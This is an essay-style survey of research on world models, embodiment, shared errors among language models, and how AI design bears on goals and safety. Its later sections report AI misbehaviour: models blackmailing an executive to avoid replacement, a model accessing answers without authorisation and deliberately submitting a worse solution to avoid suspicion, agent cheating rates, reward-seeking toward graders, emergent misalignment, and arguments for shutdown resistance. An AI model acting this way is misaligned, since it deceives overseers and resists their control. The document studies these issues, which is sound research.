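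World models need a lot of data. The whole collection held 6,692 hours of recorded robot action, and the fitted curve suggests that the models were close to the lowest error they could reach with that data and training method. Training them on longer chains of predictions lowered that minimum. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told Transformer that current ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The first-person video they need is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

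LeCun's company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), has published research but has not released a product. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, reports that LeCun has suggested it may not have one for about five years. The company's vice-president, Michael Rabbat, described a "research and building phase" in September 2026, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article.

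The most informative result from AMI's researchers is about planning far ahead. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked several predictors, each working over longer steps than the one below. The top one plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the level below, so a person doesn't have to supply them. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels took less computation.

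The higher levels kept the robot's position but dropped its leg pose, which changes too fast to predict over long steps. LeCun had hoped for this kind of abstraction, and nobody had specified it. It did not appear in the two simulated object-handling tasks, where everything changed at roughly the same speed.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence that information about action changes what a network learns. In videos of real robots, the room differs between clips but hardly changes within one, so an encoder can predict well by recording which room is shown and leaving out the arm. The encoder did this, and the resulting plans were no better than keeping the arm still. Zhang and colleagues then added a second task, in which the network had to identify the movement that came between two successive summaries from the encoder. An encoder that left out the arm would fail at this task,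 and adding it made the plans useful.

V-JEPA 2's encoder never received action data and still kept enough information about the arm to control it, so training on actions is not the only way to preserve that information. The actions in these videos also came from human operators. An AI version of the kitten experiment would train two copies of one network on the same visual input, with one choosing its own movements and the other moved passively. None of these robot studies made that comparison. Zhang and colleagues also scored their real-robot plans only against recordings, and they name control of a physical robot as a next step.

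### What models without senses know about concepts

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested language models on concepts for which grounding should matter. They used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some questions had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were about how strongly people experience what the word refers to by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, or how much they use their hands, legs, mouth, head or torso in dealing with it. The researchers gave the same questions to versions of GPT and to Google's PaLM and Gemini.

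The models' ratings matched people's best on questions unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings connected with vision. These models were newer and stronger in other ways too, but the improvement was concentrated in visual ratings, which suggests that the images contributed. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as useful because comparing them with people helps to separate what language contributes to a concept from what the senses contribute.

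The finding gives limited support to the claim that senses change what a system learns. The ratings measure how people say they experience things, so a model that misjudges how much a rose involves the hands may still have learned how to prune one. Training on text also seems to close part of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later experiment in which training models on some of the human ratings improved their performance substantially. The models improved without a sense of touch, perhaps because they already had much of the relevant knowledge and learned how people use the scale, or perhaps because the training reorganised what they had learned before. The agreement between vision and language models about which things are similar also suggests that text contains much of the information in pictures.

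### A game board and a city map

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network can learn the layout of a world from only a list of moves. They trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. A second, simple network could predict the state of each square from the first one's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the first network was untrained.

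The researchers tested whether the network used this board by altering the network's internal activity to flip a disc. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network had recovered the board and was using it to choose moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result in 2024, when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models' directions were almost always legal, but the models often treated two routes ending at the same corner differently. A model with a coherent map should treat such routes alike, because the same turns are possible after both. The map the researchers reconstructed from one model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations, some of them passing over other streets.

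The flaw became visible when the researchers forced a model trained on the shortest routes to take a wrong but legal turn about once in a hundred steps. It then completed only about two-thirds of its journeys, down from nearly all. The theorem that capable agents must have a world model does not apply to such a model, because it is competent only when nothing forces it off its route.

A lack of senses cannot explain the difference between the two results, since the Othello network had none either. Variety in the data is a better explanation. Li's network was trained on games of random legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello, a network trained this way did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. In the taxi experiments, models trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on the shortest routes.

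This suggests that a body might help because acting in the world produces the varied experience that expert examples leave out. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn sees where it leads. If that is the main benefit, a body is a convenient way to get such data, but simulated wandering could replace it.

### Adding a body late

The most direct test of whether general intelligence has to begin with a body is to add one to a system trained without it. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on text and images. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots so that it can turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" into movements. In Google DeepMind's 2023 tests of RT-2, a network trained on the robot data alone did far worse than the same network first trained on text and images from the web.

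Zholus and colleagues tested two newer models of this type, π0-FAST and π0.5, alongside RoboJEPA on a real robot arm. The figures are the percentages of trials that succeeded.

| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |

At first sight the two designs have opposite profiles. The models that began with language did best on the hardest task and worst on the easy ones, while RoboJEPA got worse as the tasks got harder. But picking something up and placing it elsewhere includes grasping and lifting it. A robot that manages the whole sequence half the time can evidently lift things, so its zero on lifting probably reflects a failure to follow the instruction. Zholus and colleagues suspect the same, because words such as "lift" are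 rare in the data on which the language-based models had their final training. They also warn that the systems are not directly comparable, since a picture of the finished task and a sentence about it give a robot different information. (RoboJEPA's 27% is not a decline from V-JEPA 2 either, because it had no intermediate pictures.)

Language can also be added to a system that first learned from its senses. This has worked at least moderately well, as has adding a body to a system that first learned language. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without any language, to a language model. The combined system answered questions about videos as well as or better than other systems of its size, and it scored 84% on one of the tests, which covered perception and physical reasoning.

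Some companies doubt that starting from language will be enough. Embo (2026), a robotics startup, says today's robot skills are fragile and often fail with unfamiliar objects. It is training a model from scratch on internet video because it thinks language models cannot handle streaming video and rapid movement. Embo has a product to promote, but success rates of about half on tabletop tasks, which a person would hardly ever fail, give its description some support.

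A body is not necessary for abstract work, since language models without one solved five of the six problems at a mathematical olympiad. For physical work, the question remains open. Robots that were trained on language first and given a body later have learned some simple tasks, but nobody has shown that they can learn the range of things a person does with two hands. The success of language models also doesn't show whether intelligence could arise without any embodied experience, because the text they learned from was written almost entirely by people with bodies and conveys those people's physical experience second-hand.

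## How alike today's models behave and err

Controlled experiments change one design choice at a time, but mostly in small models. The models people use are far more capable, and anyone can put the same questions to all of them. However, their developers made many design choices differently and disclose few of them, so comparing these models can show how alike they are, but usually not why.

### Correcting agreement for chance

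Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are alike than shared right ones. A factual question usually has one right answer, so even very different models will agree when they find it. There are many possible wrong answers, so two models that keep giving the same wrong answers probably have something in common, such as the texts they learned from or the way they reason.

Accurate models also often agree by chance, and a fair comparison has to subtract this agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Since each question has three wrong options, they will pick the same one on about 1.3 of those 4. They will therefore give the same answer to about 65.3 questions.

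Now suppose that both models are in fact wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong option on 9 of them. Each model makes 20 errors, so at least one model is wrong on 28 questions and both are right on the other 72. They give the same answer to 72 + 9 = 81 questions, and the corrected score is

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.45

A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The raw figure of 81% is hard to interpret without the correction, because two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate would agree on 90% of the questions.

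*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version called CAPA. It compares the probabilities each model gives to all the options, rather than only their chosen answers, so two models that narrowly prefer different options do not count as disagreeing completely. Both versions assume that the wrong options are equally plausible. If one is much more plausible than the others, two models can both choose it without being especially alike.

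### How often models share wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong (9 out of 12, or 75%, in the example above). They applied it to the published answers on two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
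|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. The models' differences from human ratings were correlated there too.

More accurate models shared more errors. On Helm, the fitted formula predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will share 60% of their wrong answers. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace.

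Some models that look independent may be closely related. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. On two sets of difficult questions, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

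Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an exam used on the Helm leaderboard, contain an error. If a model scores 90%, several of its ten errors per hundred questions may be right answers marked wrong. Strong models would share these apparent errors. However, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on the questions that fewest models got right, where faulty keys should be most common, so faulty keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

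Shared errors reduce the value of asking several models for a second opinion. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

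Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. If two models each accept a share p of the false claims, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p at 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared false answers only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the p² term stays the same. When the team read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and this rate from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the team read the verdicts another way, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

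The models are still far from identical. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports how often every model in a group got the same question wrong. On MATH-500, where models write out their answers, this happened for 5.2% of problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions covered. The MATH-500 result is more informative because GPQA questions have four options, so at least one of 52 models guessing independently would almost certainly be right.

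Models newer than those in the 2025 studies still share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten families of tests. Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, they used the errors of the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would agree by chance. This method shows which pairs are unusually alike, but it cannot detect what all the models have in common.

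Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models would make the same errors by comparing their writing on unrelated topics. They had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Models whose writing shared more structure by this measure tended to share more wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. When five models voted, groups chosen for varied structure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit was small partly because the models, from 20 providers, offered little variety to choose from.

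Some reported correlations are higher still, but they overstate the similarity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions. When an event that every sensible forecaster considers unlikely happens, they all make a large error in the same direction. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between three models' errors in estimating what people in nine countries consider important about their culture. Each error is the model's estimate minus the same human figure, so the human figures alone make the errors correlate. The reported correlations are not corrected for either effect.

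### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Requests with no right answer allow more variety, so similar answers to them are more surprising. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Among the 25 models they examined in detail, the average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

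Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise phone cases. Two models also produced an identical motto for a social media page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so that match is weak evidence that separately developed systems behave alike.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They instead compared answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models may therefore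 mean little more than that both answered the question.

An effect remains after this correction. Even with settings meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs of answers in the original study had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of the pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from comparing answers by the same model, so it mainly shows that each model repeats itself.

Counting how often models express the same idea shows their similarity more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, the share was 90.2%. However, time was an unusually favourable topic for finding similarity, since its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The river is also an ancient human metaphor,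 and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of them came from language models.

Kim and colleagues cite Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett's finding that, on creative tasks, language models' responses are much more similar to each other than people's are. This suggests that the questions alone don't explain the similarity.

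### Shared text, shared design or shared intelligence

Nearly all of these models are transformers trained on similar text, so their similarity cannot be attributed to intelligence itself. Shared errors are especially hard to explain that way, because modelling the world accurately would lead capable systems to the same right answers. Sharing wrong answers requires another common influence, such as the same misleading sources or the same inductive bias.

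*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes the models' similarity to shared training text. It collected 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems from four families of language model. The families differed in accuracy but tended to make errors in the same direction on the same features, with average correlations above 0.9. Later training may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

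Few studies compare errors across architectures. Goel and colleagues included a small test that used CAPA scores to compare two Falcon models, one Mamba and one transformer, with two transformers from other companies.

| Comparison model | Training stage | Falcon Mamba | Falcon transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Before instruction training | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Mistral | Before instruction training | 0.011 | 0.024 |
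| Llama 3.1 | After instruction training | 0.067 | 0.173 |
| Mistral | After instruction training | 0.058 | 0.158 |

The two Falcon models scored 0.062 with each other before instruction training and 0.111 after. Goel and colleagues suggest from this that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But the Mamba model's score is less than half the transformer's in every row of the table, as one would expect if architecture mattered. The test included only one Mamba design, and the two Falcon models had different training histories, so it is weak evidence for either view.

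Changing the training objective may also change a model's errors. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026), mDeBERTa classified product reviews as positive or negative. Its errors overlapped with those of three large language models by only about 24%. mDeBERTa is also a transformer, but it reads text in both directions at once and is much smaller, so the study cannot isolate the cause of the low overlap.

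The evidence on diffusion models is less direct. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) tested diffusion and standard language models on questions with swapped letters, missing words or lookalike characters. A simple classifier could detect altered questions from either type's internal activity with more than 93% accuracy, yet the two types behaved differently. The study suggests the difference arises when the models produce their answers. It does not measure whether the two types make the same mistakes on ordinary questions.

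Vision research has compared more architectures. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a chance-corrected score like the one above to compare image classifiers with people. Convolutional networks made very similar errors, and a network with recurrent connections modelled on the primate visual system behaved much like an ordinary convolutional network. The networks' agreement with people was barely above chance. These networks had learned from the same kind of labelled photographs, so shared data could again explain the similarity between them.

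More data seems to make vision networks more like people. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared convolutional networks and vision transformers on 11 four-sided shapes, from a square to an irregular quadrilateral. People's speed and accuracy at finding the odd one out had shown which shapes they found hard to tell apart. The researchers checked whether the networks' internal representations placed the same shapes close together. In the best networks, the distances between shapes correlated at nearly 0.9 with those based on people's performance, compared with 0.68 for a model based on explicit properties such as parallel sides and right angles.

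Researchers fitted a formula that predicted how human-like a network was from its design features, then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the size of the training dataset reduced the explained variation (R²) by 0.84, while shuffling the architecture reduced it by 0.23. Transformers had a modest advantage, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17) when the comparison included only vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. This suggests that much of the transformers' apparent advantage came from comparing them with older networks. It does not prove that the architectures are equivalent, because a smaller comparison is less able to detect a real difference.

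The networks also predicted human performance on a memory test with 68 shapes better than a symbolic model did. However, they were worse than people at matching photographs with abstract drawings, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle.

### One general factor and uneven abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single general factor. Language models show the same pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that one dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) to explain the scores of 29 models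 on 27 tasks.

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how they work. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 20, 40 and 60 on one test and 30, 50 and 70 on another. One number per model predicts every score, whether or not the models use the same algorithm. Models on public leaderboards differ enormously in size and training data, and increasing either tends to improve most scores at once, which is enough to produce a general factor. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such a factor can also arise from many independent abilities if each test draws on a large number of them.

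The factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Transformers and recurrent networks can have nearly equal averages on standard benchmarks but very different scores on exact recall, so a set of tests with more recall tasks could reveal a second dimension. A test of an ability that every model lacks adds nothing to the factor, because every model scores zero and there is no variation to explain.

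*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scored models on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Apart from people with brain damage, few people could do university mathematics but remember nothing from one day to the next.

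This profile fits Karpathy's argument that language models, unlike animals, face little pressure to be competent at everything. It is evidence that these models differ in kind from people, although part of the gap may close as developers add memory systems. However, the profile is based on a human standard, and a test built around what language models do well, such as recalling facts from thousands of fields, would make people's abilities look uneven.

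### Different habits in similar models

Models built by broadly the same recipe can still behave very differently. When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or declined to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis calls the share of wrong answers among these failures the model's "hallucination rate". Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

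These rates measure a model's tendency to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, not how much it knows. If two models each knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, a model with a rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and a model with a rate of 4% would give one or two. Both would have the same accuracy score, but someone relying on their answers would soon notice the difference.

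Cheating rates vary even more. Gray Swan, a security startup, measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Among the leading models of three rival companies, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, in 62.8%. The two Google models were therefore further apart than the three leading models.

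GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of the four models above but cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, so a single scale of honesty does not describe these models well. Cheating rates also vary widely among similar systems, from under 1% of runs to over 60%. A diffusion or recurrent model that cheated in 30% of runs would therefore not show an effect of architecture. To separate the effects of architecture and late training, researchers would need several models of each design with similar late training.

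## Whether design affects an AI's goals and safety

Measuring what an AI knows and can do does not show what goals it will pursue. According to one well-known argument, even very different AI systems would be dangerous in the same ways if they pursued long-term goals. Several researchers reply that a system's design determines whether it has such goals.

### Different ends, similar means

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, so a system could be equally skilled at curing malaria or making paperclips. Some philosophers object that a highly intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on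 them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist, a system could know them without being moved by them.

This claim, the orthogonality thesis, is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that every way of building an AI is equally likely to produce every goal, so design could still matter a great deal.

A related claim, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). For example, a system trying to cure malaria and one trying to make paperclips would both have to stay switched on to succeed, and both could use money and computing power.

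In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised agents. For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first one time in ten, so staying on is better under 90% of possible goals. But training does not produce goals at random, and trained systems are not ideal agents, so the share of real systems that would resist shutdown could be very different.

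If both claims are right, general intelligences could have quite different final goals and still behave alike in some of the ways that matter most for safety. This would only partly support the distinctness claim. It would also mean that seeing a system resist shutdown tells us little about its final goals.

Instrumental convergence assumes that the system pursues goals over a long period. Suppose a system produces one unit of something a day, but could instead spend the first ten days gathering resources that would double its output. Over T days, it would produce T units without the resources and 2(T − 10) with them, so gathering them increases total output only if T is more than 20. A system whose goal ends with its current answer would gain nothing from those resources. Deep Blue planned many moves ahead, but its plans included only chess moves, not ways to get more electricity.

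### Separate services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent. Each service would have a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and would stop when it finished. None would need a goal beyond its task. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything. AI could then improve itself very quickly without any one system having plans for the future.

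The main objection is that agents are more useful. In a 2016 essay, Gwern argued that a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which actions to take will outperform one that only answers requests, so customers will pay for agents. This has mostly happened. Transformer describes current language models as able to do many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, and developers sell one general model for all of them rather than thousands of specialised services.

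Drexler did not deny that companies would build agents, but he argued that even a long project can consist of limited tasks. To plan a railway, for example, one service could propose routes, another could estimate their costs and a third could look for errors, while people chose among the options. Today's systems fit this description better than the objection implies, since a company may run thousands of copies of one model, each handling a single request and then stopping. But the copies share the same parameters, so if training gave the model a long-range goal, every copy would have it. Drexler's argument relies on the services being independent enough to check one another, which models do poorly when they make many of the same errors.

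### An AI that only explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and twelve co-authors proposed a different way to avoid long-range goals in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part would act in the world or receive rewards for what happened there.

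The system would keep every plausible theory, weighted by its probability given the data, and average over them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

Bengio and colleagues want to use a system that averages over theories, weighting each by its probability, both for research and as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action. One theory, with a probability of 90%, implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and another, with a probability of 10%, implies a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, although a system that used only the most probable theory would have allowed it.

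A critic can object that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for the available action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. On a small scale, a simple search over possible movements has already turned V-JEPA 2's predictor into a robot controller.

The proposal's defenders can reply that people would have to add the loop and supply the goal. The danger would then be misuse or a badly chosen goal, not a hidden purpose in the predictor. The guardrail could also block questions whose answers would probably lead to harm. These replies address the worry about unintended goals but not the one about competition, because a company with a powerful predictor would have a strong commercial reason to add the loop.

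A predictor could also affect the world through its answers, for example by forecasting a bank run that happens only because people read the forecast. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the real-world effects of answers out of training, so that training never rewards an answer for making itself come true. This is harder to guarantee if developers keep adding new data, because the data will eventually include the consequences of earlier answers.

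### Language models as simulators

A language model that has only learned to predict text already resembles a predictor without goals of its own. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared such a model to a physics engine, which can simulate a falling rock or a flying bird without being either. On this view, the model can simulate many characters, and any goals in its output belong to them. The prompt determines which character appears, so the opening of a kind doctor's letter brings out a different one than a blackmailer's threat does.

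The training objective gives some support to this view. During pretraining, the network predicts the next word of a text that somebody has already written. Its guess cannot change what follows, so training has no way to favour guesses that steer events.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a test in *Nature* in 2023 based on the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. When a language model plays this part and the user asks it to reveal the object, regenerating its reply can produce a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The model did not select one object at the start, and it may similarly not have selected one character to simulate.

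A model that only simulates a scheming character can do the same damage as one that really schemes if it has access to a bank account. Developers also rarely release a model that has only learned to predict text. They train it to play one character, usually a helpful assistant, and then reward it for completing tasks, which favours outputs that steer events.

Defenders of the simulator view reply that later training mostly selects and adjusts a character the model could already simulate. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none. When the training data contained the same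 code but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model gave almost no malicious answers.

Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant. Somebody who secretly plants security flaws is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while somebody who writes the same code to help a teacher is not. This suggests that a language model's goals depend heavily on the character its training implies. It also suggests that a system that had never learned from human text would generalise differently, because it would not have learned about human characters.

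### Values from human text and values from reward

Adam Marblestone thinks learning from human writing makes language models safer. He told Transformer that the values they learn from a massive sample of it are "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". He said the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by turning these models into products before it did the same with agents that learn only from their own experience.

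A well-known example of the alternative is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described for OpenAI in 2016. The game, *CoastRunners*, gave points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress towards the finish. The agent learned by trial and error to maximise its score. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

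The people who chose the reward had treated a means as an end, because hitting targets usually helps a player win a race but is not the race's purpose. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix people's final and instrumental goals this way, even when a system learns the reward function from people.

Language models also exploit faulty rewards, so the boat example does not show that training on human text would have prevented the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The boat agent had no concept of cheating or of being caught, but the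 language model knew about both from human text and used that knowledge to hide what it had done.

Human text also contains human faults. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 language models in fictional companies as email assistants. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour in a system that pursues a long-range goal. But a simulator of human stories might also produce it, since a story that mentions both a threat and a secret usually goes on to use the secret. A capable agent that had never read anything might behave the same way if the cause is instrumental reasoning, but might not if the cause is imitation.

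Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Marblestone that agents that learn from reward could be very dangerous. In *Reward Function Design*, he asks which reward functions, if any, would lead to agents that are not "ruthless power-seeking consequentialists". He suggests studying human social instincts, which seem to prove that such functions exist. On his account of the brain, people learn throughout their lives from an innate reward system that makes kindness and other people's approval rewarding in themselves. An AI that learned the same way but lacked those instincts would have no built-in reason to care about anyone.

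This weakens the contrast between human text and reward. An agent that learned only from reward could have humane values if somebody knew how to write the right reward function, but nobody does yet. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a health assistant for changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL*, an essay that models reward training mathematically, argued that a powerful agent might suggest a pleasant exercise routine, but might score higher by forcing the user to exercise under threat and preventing anyone from switching it off. Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward as problems appear, but that works only while the agent accepts corrections.

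### Whether reward training makes models follow the grader

A system can earn a high reward without having reward as its goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how hard it is to tell what goal a trained agent is pursuing. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which earned the same reward during training as seeking the coin.

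Language models could also learn the goal of satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one example they selected, a version of OpenAI's o3 received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4".

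Simply telling a model what its grader prefers is a poor test, because a capable model may recognise the test or disbelieve the statement. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. They made two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

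gap = R(grader likes it, users dislike it) − R(grader dislikes it, users like it)

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and 1 for a model that always followed the grader. Teaching the model only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because the model might have assumed that users shared it. The styles were choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. In other tests, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

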